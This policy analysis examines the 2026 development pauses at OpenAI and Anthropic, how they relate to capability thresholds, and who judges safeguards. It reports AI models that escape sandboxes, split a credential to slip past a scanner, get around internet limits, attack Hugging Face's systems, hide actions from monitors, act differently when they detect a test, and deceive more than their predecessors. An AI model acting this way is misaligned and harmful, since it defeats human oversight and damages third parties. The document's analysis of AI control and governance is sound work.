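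Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's expertise, which could help them detect when a rung has been reached. The institute's American counterpart has about an eighth of its budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But China would have to accept a close American ally as a judge, and Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that the United States has been asking G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying Politico, reports internal disagreements and a very tight timetable as further obstacles.

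The leaders are due to sign the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, a year after Burnham presented it to a parliamentary committee. He told the committee that the world could not wait that long. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 89 days, they would grow about sixteenfold over that year.

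## Did a pre-set trigger cause any of the 2026 pauses?

A pre-set trigger clearly caused only one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic paused, delayed or withheld something at least ten times in 2026, and they gave a capability threshold as the sole reason only once. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the company's top level, for cyberattack skills.

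| What stopped | When | What prompted it | Did a threshold require it? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos | February to June | Anthropic thought it too dangerous for the public | Unclear | Anthropic's decision |
| OpenAI: staff use of a long-running model | Ended some weeks before 20 July | Unwanted actions during internal use | No | New tests and monitoring |
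| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, probably from late July | Hugging Face incident | No | Stronger security and monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating | Partly | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Several weeks in summer | Two incidents | None reported | Unclear |
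| OpenAI: Astra work that missed new security controls | From 7 August, lifted piece by piece | Tests that could not rule out Critical | Yes | Moving each job to the new controls |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model got around its internet restrictions | No | Repairs and simulated attacks |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in late September | Tests showing more deception than in its predecessor | No | Still in force |
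| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Moved from November to January | Security and alignment work | No | Anthropic's decision |
| Anthropic: general release of some newer models | In force on 30 November | Weak filters against misuse | Unclear | Better filters |

Four of the ten cases followed incidents in which a model did something its developer did not want. One followed a threshold, one followed both an incident and a threshold, and one followed a test result. In the other three, the company apparently made a general judgment that a model or its protections were not ready. OpenAI's restrictions in July and August overlapped. If they count as one slowdown, there are eight cases, and a threshold alone caused none of them.

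In its accounts, OpenAI attributes each decision to "we" and does not name a person or committee. Its leadership makes such decisions under its framework, as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do under Anthropic's policy.

### The incidents

OpenAI's earliest case concerned a model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff told the model to post the results of one task only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them there. In another task, it split a credential in two to get it past a security scanner.

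OpenAI's tests before deployment had not covered such behaviour, so the model had no threshold to cross. The company withdrew the model from staff, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session, not just single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged those they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access. It has not said when this pause began or how long it lasted.

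The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much larger. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on models that had reduced safeguards and should have had no internet access. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model, each working on a task) escaped their sandbox and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems.

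OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to May. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software store, and on 26 May an agent gained unintended access to the internet. A team at OpenAI had noticed both behaviours by late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand their significance. They had the store rebuilt and restarted the tests. Agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI did not discover this until 19 July, 54 days after the first internet access.

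A better trigger might have prevented the breach, but only if it were based on the models' behaviour. OpenAI found that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it had not run monitors on these tests. It also admits that it should have responded faster to some early signs, and it has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

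After the breach, OpenAI barred its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let work resume job by job. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the breach and Astra's test results as background to that pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI insists its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

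The dates suggest that the breach caused the two-week pause. On 30 July, a week before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, according to Altman, the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. It is more likely that both the breach and the conclusion about Astra delayed the larger run, which OpenAI held back until 28 August, since that run was meant for future versions of Astra.

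Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

### The September pause

By late August, OpenAI had a trigger based on behaviour. When its monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

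On 20 September, a research model working on a search task found a gap in its internet restrictions. The system that looks up web addresses could still reach the outside world, and the model used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes OpenAI's report that the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was about five times the limit OpenAI had set a month earlier.

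OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once that assumption failed, OpenAI stopped the run. It later made a separate decision to pause other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. A failed assumption in a safety case works much like a trigger, but OpenAI seems to have decided only afterwards how much work to stop.

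OpenAI did state an exit condition at the start of the pause. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run further simulated attacks on the system. It then set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It never resumed training the model that had caused the incident.

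So the pause did more than let time pass, but there is less outside confirmation of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

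### Astra and the Critical level

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, and it paused any Astra work that did not yet meet these requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

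Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

This was still a smaller stop than the framework's wording suggests. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the necessary safeguards. OpenAI listed new controls within a day of its finding and let work that met them continue. It could reply that the halt rule did not yet apply, because it had not concluded that Astra was Critical. On that reading, it did more than the framework required.

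Over the next three weeks, OpenAI collected more evidence. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. Security experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser, where it built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

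OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical in the same post in which it called the safeguards sufficient for release, so it never publicly rated Astra Critical while considering the protections inadequate. The effective trigger was the looser standard of 7 August, "cannot rule out". If OpenAI had waited until it was sure, the rule would not have stopped any work.

Release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The ordinary version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers got the full capabilities at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems.

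The company's case for release addressed malicious users and misbehaviour by the model itself. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a set of attempts to get around its protections, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for misbehaviour, it used the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face breach and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

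Outside testers were less sure, according to a secondhand account from 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice and produces a podcast. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe. About half the time, the model detected that it was being tested. It also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

The testers' doubt weakens the result on tempting targets but does not erase it. If Astra also recognised about half of OpenAI's tests, it still left the targets alone in the other half. But the real share could be higher, because researchers may miss cases in which a model recognises a test without writing that it has. The restrictions at release also protect more against malicious users than against a model that might act badly on its own, which was the testers' concern. For that risk, OpenAI relied partly on monitors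 that read the model's reasoning, which are less useful if the model writes less when it expects a reader.

An inconclusive test does not show that a model is dangerous, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk but does not require certainty. The framework also gives outside testers no power to delay a release, so their uncertainty did not extend the pause.

### Delays that no threshold required

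OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. The framework rates models on what they can do, so more deception alone would not raise a model's level. The Critical level may still have contributed indirectly. OpenAI wrote in September that a model with Astra's cyber skills needs a very high standard of alignment, and a more deceptive successor with similar skills would have had trouble meeting it.

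Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to classify. Tech Trenches points out that a version of the company's prospectus filed on 26 October already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month". Anthropic did not announce that it had met its automated-research threshold until 10 November, so it chose to wait before the threshold formally applied.

The approaching threshold may well have influenced the choice to delay. METR was inside Anthropic measuring the acceleration at the time, and within a week of that filing Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. But according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, the delay was meant to strengthen security and alignment. That purpose matches neither of the two situations in which the policy requires a delay.

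The Mythos delay was two to three times as long as the pretraining delay. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. He did not publicly discuss the delay's effect on that lead until October. On 30 November, Anthropic was also withholding some newer models from general release until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improved.

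Anthropic now has one pre-set rule that automatically delays work. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei announced the rule at the end of November, too late to have caused any of the ten cases.

### How often a rung led to a pause

The small number of threshold pauses could mean that developers ignore their thresholds, or that few thresholds call for a stop. Counting the rungs that companies reached in 2026 helps to separate these explanations. There were at least five:

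- OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time in February.
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the company's cyber alert threshold, also in February.
- Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity.
- GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in self-improvement in November.
- Anthropic met its automated-research threshold in November.

Of the five ratings, only Astra's was at a halt level, and it caused a partial pause. The other four were at warning levels, which do not by themselves require a pause, and none led to one.

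This fits the view that ladders produce few pauses because developers have written few halt levels, and it gives little reason to think that developers ignore the ones they have. But one case is weak evidence. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra 17 days after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models. By then it was already rebuilding its research systems, and Altman was talking publicly about slowing down. The episode doesn't show whether OpenAI would have paused work on Astra in a quieter month.

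The incidents also involved risks that the thresholds did not cover. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had rated High, one level below the threshold for a halt. A capability threshold low enough to stop that model would also have stopped many others. A rule that stops a run when a model reaches the internet without permission would have applied to the right model in May.

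### Checking a company's dates

Nearly all these dates come from the companies themselves, which is the main basis for Tech Trenches' complaint that outsiders cannot audit Anthropic's calendar. The blogger also points out that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors in October as a business risk and to the public in November as a safety measure. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement. The blogger does not attribute the rise to the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, but concludes that investors did not treat the six-week delay as a cost.

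The legal risk of a false prospectus is the best reply so far, but it does not show that the original schedule was realistic or that the extra weeks went into security. Amodei also points to embedded evaluators, who have begun work at Anthropic, as a safeguard. They could compare the company's internal schedule with its public one, provided they are allowed to publish what they find.

Pauses after incidents are somewhat easier to check because the incidents often leave evidence outside the company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and METR and Redwood Research later published their own investigation. This evidence confirms the reason for OpenAI's pause but not its length. A precautionary delay leaves no such evidence, so to confirm one, an evaluator would need to have seen the schedule before the company changed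 it.

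## Who judges that safeguards suffice, and can that judgment stop a pause?

Most halt rules combine two conditions. Work stops only if a model has reached a capability threshold and the people in charge judge the safeguards around it inadequate. If they judge the safeguards good enough, no pause follows, however capable the model is. The conditions can combine in four ways:

| Threshold reached? | Safeguards sufficient? | Result | Example |
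|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Work continues | Anthropic put its July 2026 models short of its automated-research threshold and rated their risk low |
| No | No | The rule does not apply, so any pause is a separate decision | The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was comparable to one OpenAI had rated below its halt level, and no monitors were running |
| Yes | Yes | Work continues | OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyberattack skills and released it with protections |
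| Yes | No | Work stops | OpenAI held back work on GPT-6 Astra in August until it met new controls |

The August case is only approximate, because OpenAI had not yet confirmed the Critical rating.

A dispute about the threshold can matter little to whether work pauses. METR was less sure than Anthropic that Anthropic's July models were still below the threshold, but both rated the risk low, so a rule that required both conditions for a pause would have let work continue whichever of them was right.

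The threshold also matters less over time, because once one model crosses it, its successors normally will too. The developer then needs a new judgment about safeguards for each one, and each judgment is another chance to make a mistake. If assessors approve inadequate safeguards one time in ten, the chance that they do so at least once in eight such cases is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

### How a developer argues that its safeguards suffice

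The main document is usually a safety case, which breaks a broad claim, such as "staff can use this new model without risking a catastrophe", into smaller claims that evidence can support. For a model with strong hacking skills, the smaller claims might be that the model cannot leave its sandbox, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff would stop it in time.

If the sandbox fails once in 100 attempts and the monitors miss one escape in 20, the model gets out unnoticed once in 2,000 attempts, provided the two failures are unrelated. But a model clever enough to find a flaw in the sandbox may also be good at hiding from monitors. If the monitors miss half of the escapes, the model gets out unnoticed once in 200 attempts. OpenAI had a linked failure like this in September, when a model got around its internet restrictions and the automatic stop OpenAI expected did not happen.

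Developers support the smaller claims with several kinds of evidence, and outsiders can check some of it much more easily than the rest.

| Evidence | What testers can check | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team results, from people who attack the safeguards on purpose | How often known attacks succeed, and how long they take | Whether real attackers will be more skilled or more patient |
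| Monitoring coverage | The share of activity that monitors see, and the share of planted violations they catch | Whether a model's own violations would look like the planted ones |
| Safety case | Whether each stated assumption holds, such as a blocked internet connection | Whether the case covers every way things could go wrong |
| Residual-risk rating, an estimate of the danger left once safeguards are in place | Very little before an accident | How likely a catastrophe is, and how much risk is acceptable |

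Even for the parts that can be tested, testing reveals more about common failures than rare ones. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of such situations. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs without misbehavior.

A clean test result is also weaker evidence when the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage its developer's work if it expected to get away with it. Their test always exposes such a model unless the model recognises the test, and the model recognises half of all tests, roughly the rate outside testers reported for GPT-6 Astra. A harmless model always passes and a dangerous one passes half the time, so one pass lowers the 20% only to about 11%. Five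 passes would lower it to under 1% if recognising one test made the model no more likely to recognise the next. But if the model recognises either every test of that kind or none, the figure stays at 11% however often the assessors repeat the test.

### The possible judges

Today each company judges whether its own safeguards suffice. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, described an alternative in *How to pace the US frontier*. A government would appoint several outside risk assessors and give each of them employee-level access to every frontier company. The assessors would estimate the risk each company would create over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company whose average was over a legal limit would have to reduce its risk.

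The group's example of a limit is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%. The group calls the figure "enormously high" and compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight-hour. It proposes 1% because its illustrative estimate for development at full speed is a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover.

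| Judge | Access | Independence | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Complete | Low, since its revenue depends on the answer | Complete |
| Embedded evaluators, as METR works at Anthropic | Most internal systems | Takes no payment, but the company chose it | None |
| Government agency, in Amodei's plan | Tests, company reports and embedded evaluators | No stake in the company, but open to political pressure | Could block training, internal use or release |
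| Licensed assessors, in the AI Futures Project's plan | Employee-level | Appointed by government, though companies would still lobby them | Indirect, through the government's limit |

None of these judges has all three of full access, real independence and the power to stop work. Amodei's plan comes closest because it combines two of them. Evaluators inside the company would supply the knowledge, and an agency could order a halt.

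The company is a weak judge of its own safeguards even if everyone acts in good faith. At Anthropic, one of the two people who decide is the Responsible Scaling Officer. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as co-founder Sam McCandlish, who by his own account also leads much of the company's safety work. He probably knows the safeguards better than any outsider could, but he is judging work he directs at a company he helped found.

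### What embedded evaluators have been able to do

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

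Other evaluators have less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can also challenge.

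These terms followed some hard bargaining. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. The companies also choose their reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research. This dependence is mild, but a developer could punish an unwelcome report by ending METR's access altogether.

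The best evidence of what such access can produce comes from METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, which McCandlish says was separate from the embedded scheme. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers can therefore learn that METR disagreed with Anthropic about the July models, but they cannot check most of the reasons.

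METR published its review five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic must have known METR's view earlier, since it had the right to redact the review, but it based the announcement on its own forecasts, so METR's influence is hard to judge. The timing also matters for a halt rule because the review came 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models METR assessed. If METR had found their safeguards inadequate, Anthropic would already have been using those models for months.

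So far, embedded evaluators have been able to observe, interview, disagree and publish. Nothing in the terms that Anthropic and NDTV describe lets them delay a training run or a release.

### When a rival cuts corners

A developer can also change its judgment because of what competitors do. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) highlights a clause OpenAI added to its framework in 2025 that allows weaker safeguards once a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without safeguards. When it adopted the clause, OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

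Other companies' clauses change different parts of the rule. Google's clause lowers the standard for sufficient security, Meta's uniqueness test could keep a model below the threshold, and Anthropic's exception for a lost lead removes the requirement to pause.

The argument for such clauses is sound when the danger is misuse. If attackers can already use an equally capable model with no protections, strict filters on a second model will annoy customers and stop very few attacks. The argument does not apply to loss of control, because one company's failure to control its model does not make another company's model safer to run, and two uncontrolled models are more dangerous than one. A clause that covered only misuse would avoid this problem.

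Several companies with such clauses can also lower one another's standards. Suppose one developer releases a model with weak protections. A competitor relaxes its own but stays slightly stricter, as OpenAI promised to. A third company compares itself with both and settles a little above the weaker. Each step looks reasonable to the company taking it, but the industry ends up near the standard of its least careful member. Commercial pressure adds to the problem because, as 80,000 Hours points out, every week of holding back lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. An absolute minimum that no competitor's conduct could lower would prevent this decline, but the most careful company might then have to stop alone.

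### The case against relying on safety cases

The AI Futures Project published its objections to this kind of halt on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals. Under the scheme, as Westover (2026) describes it in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a company must argue convincingly that a model will neither cause harm nor escape human control. If outside auditors are unconvinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

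Westover argues that the scheme would be a poor way to set the pace even with a perfect judge, a magic box that always correctly determines whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. A company can do damage without deploying anything if thieves take its algorithms or weights, and he cites reports that outside security researchers got inside Anthropic. A halt that begins only when a model is too dangerous to deploy also begins late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A sudden halt would leave governments little time to coordinate, whereas a company that slowed down now, at a real sacrifice, would show rivals and other countries that it was serious. And a company that expected trouble whenever its models behaved badly would have a reason to release fewer of them and run fewer risky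 tests, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

His other main argument is that researchers cannot yet say, even in principle, what would convincingly show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would therefore rely on unprincipled, disputed judgments while companies pressed hard to continue. He thinks the likely result is "safetywashing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. He adds that vague standards would let regulators favour some companies, and that the scheme might halt work for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

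Westover would start with rules that need much less judgment. Congress could, for example, bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or limit the computing power they use for it. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security, researchers would develop a real science of risk assessment, and governments would try to negotiate an international ban until that science existed.

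Not all of this applies to every version of the scheme. Amodei's plan would let an agency block training as well as release, and it includes security requirements, so a company with poor security could fail them without deploying anything. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also argued for blocking internal deployment in a regime that relies on risk assessment, as Lifland and a co-author (2026) note in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. The argument about the judge applies more widely, because every version of the scheme needs someone to decide what is sufficient. Westover's six-month rule doesn't, because an inspector can check a model's age without judging how dangerous it is.

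Despite the title, the group objects more to relying on this judgment now, with today's methods, than to anyone having the power to make it. In August it called a maximum risk limit enforced by outside assessors its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that companies would pressure the assessors and that a poor version could crowd out rules that are harder to game. On 1 December, Eli Lifland, who leads much of the group's work on pacing, supported Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects the decisions to be contested and sees "many huge problems", but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

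### What the condition rewards

The strongest argument for the safeguard condition is that it gives developers an incentive to make their work safer. A halt that ignored safeguards would stop safe work along with dangerous work, and a developer that had spent heavily on protections would have to stop on the same day as one that had spent nothing. The AI Futures Project argued in August that under a risk limit, a company would gain by choosing a safer algorithm even if it was ten times less efficient. If staff caught a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, the company would also have a reason to withdraw the model and fix the cause, which a general slowdown would not provide. The extra time a risk limit provides would tend to come late, when the risk of moving too fast is greatest and stronger models can help with safety research.

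OpenAI's conduct in August offers some support. The company could not resume work on Astra without the new controls, so it had a strong reason to put them in place, although the Hugging Face breach had given it other reasons.

How large the reward is depends on how well the judge can tell good safeguards from poor ones. Let V be what continuing is worth to the company, c the extra cost of good safeguards, g the chance that good safeguards pass and p the chance that poor ones do. The company profits from building good safeguards only if

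V × (g − p) > c

Suppose continuing is worth $2 billion to a company, and good safeguards cost $300 million more than poor ones. If assessors pass 90% of good safeguards and 80% of poor ones, building good ones gains the company $200 million on average, which does not cover the extra cost. If assessors pass only 40% of poor ones, the gain is $1 billion. Good safeguards bring no gain if assessors pass everything, or if the halt is unconditional and nothing passes.

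The defence therefore needs a competent judge, and Westover doubts anyone can supply one at present. If he is right that assessors cannot yet tell whether safeguards suffice, the condition rewards persuasive documents. If he is too pessimistic, an unconditional halt gives up a real incentive to build good safeguards. Assessors' ability may well differ between risks. They can measure how well filters stop attackers from getting help with a cyberattack, but they are much worse at detecting whether a model is hiding its aims.

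A company whose safeguards are judged insufficient could still use its chips for other work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes giving companies past a threshold incentives to move resources from risky automated research to wider use of existing AI or to making further automation safer. Companies would then lose less from an unfavourable ruling, which would reduce the pressure on the judge.

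### Making the judgment harder to bend

An assessor who sees the results before setting the standard will be tempted to set one that the results meet. Writing the criteria beforehand removes that temptation. For monitoring, a criterion might be that the system catches at least 95% of the violations that an outside team plants using methods the system's designers have not seen. But fixed criteria can only cover dangers someone has thought of. Developers will also tune their systems to pass them, so assessors would need to keep part of the test secret and change it for each model.

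The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is at the frontier. An inconclusive test lets work continue if assessors have to show that safeguards are inadequate, but stops it if the developer has to show that they are adequate. The second rule would have held up the release of GPT-6 Astra, because outside testers could not tell whether it was safe. But if, as Westover assumes, nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, an honest judge would approve none, and the halt would last until the science improved. Companies and investors would press the judge hardest then, so a strict burden of proof is only useful if someone other than the company has the power to enforce it.

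Publishing dissent makes it harder for an assessor to give a weak approval. In October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Its terms at Anthropic meet part of this, but dissent published months after staff have started using a model cannot affect the decision. A better rule would require the assessor to publish its conclusion, including any disagreement among its staff, before the company decides. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would decide what risk reports must contain and whether they are good enough. Publication helps least when a company is willing to accept a bad review and carry on.

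How assessors are chosen matters too. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%. A company that picks its own reviewer can choose the most lenient and pass a 1% limit. The AI Futures Project's plan would average the estimates, and with equal weights the result is 1.5%, so the company fails. An assessor also has less reason to please a company that cannot dismiss it. The plan still leaves the government free to choose lenient assessors or to be harsher on a company it dislikes. The group warns that an ill-intentioned government could abuse a system built on subjective estimates more easily than a uniform limit on computing power.

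## When a threshold moves, which way does it go?

The people who judge whether a model has reached a threshold can usually change the threshold too, and these changes differ in kind. In an earned rise, a limit goes up because developers have shown better safeguards, as in the evolving limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026. Under a ratchet, a rule can only become stricter. In a rewrite under pressure, a company raises or drops a threshold because a model has come close to it, even though the model is no safer.

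It is hard to tell from the wording alone whether a company rewrote a threshold under pressure, because a company correcting a badly drafted threshold may write the same sentence as one dodging an inconvenient threshold. The date of the change and what happened to the remedy both help. Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a changelog going back to September 2023. The table lists the main changes by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

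| Date | Rule | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: models that can copy themselves and survive unaided | Stronger safeguards required | More testing, faster preparation | Looser |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: AI research | No threshold | New threshold | Tighter |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: longest gap between full tests | Three months | Six months | Looser |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic: help for state weapons programmes | No threshold | New threshold | Tighter |
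| Apr 2025 | OpenAI: persuasion | Covered | Not covered | Looser |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI: misaligned models in internal use | One sentence on alignment | Prominent coverage | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: theft by insiders | Security standard excludes only the most sophisticated insiders working for states | Excludes all sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that can fit two years of progress into one | Looser |
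| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay in two situations | Looser |
| Apr 2026 | Google: significant but not severe harm | No formal level | Tracked Capability Level | Tighter |
| May 2026 | Anthropic: novel biological weapons | Significant help to expert teams, with damage far beyond COVID-19 | Replaces a leading specialist, with damage at least comparable to COVID-19 | Both |
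| Jul 2026 | Anthropic: AI research | Unclear whether a steady pace of progress could count | It cannot | Looser |

Three of the changes that loosened rules came when Anthropic had recently missed the rule or would soon have to meet it. It lengthened the interval between tests after finishing one round three days late. It narrowed the security standard in the month that standard first took effect. It dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that its models were hard to place below that threshold. Two of the changes that tightened rules added thresholds that no model had reached, so they required little of the company at the time.

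### Anthropic's pause promise

The first version of Anthropic's policy matched rising capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such sentence.

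The promise had always carried an exception, which Williams and Freund trace back to a footnote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, sixteen months before dropping the promise, Anthropic weakened it by extending the exception to any rival that had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

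Since March 2025, Anthropic's AI research threshold had two levels. According to Williams and Freund, the lower one covered any model able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. If a model reached it, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than the company would like. Fourteen days later, version 3.0 removed the lower level, kept the higher one, and turned the duty to explain into a recommendation to the industry.

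This is the clearest case in the record of a threshold being rewritten under pressure. Anthropic had said publicly that its models were getting close to the threshold, and it did not justify the change by citing better safeguards. In its favour, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that same day. But Anthropic had just deleted an earlier, easier-to-measure threshold when it suggested in version 3.0 that adding such thresholds might be sensible.

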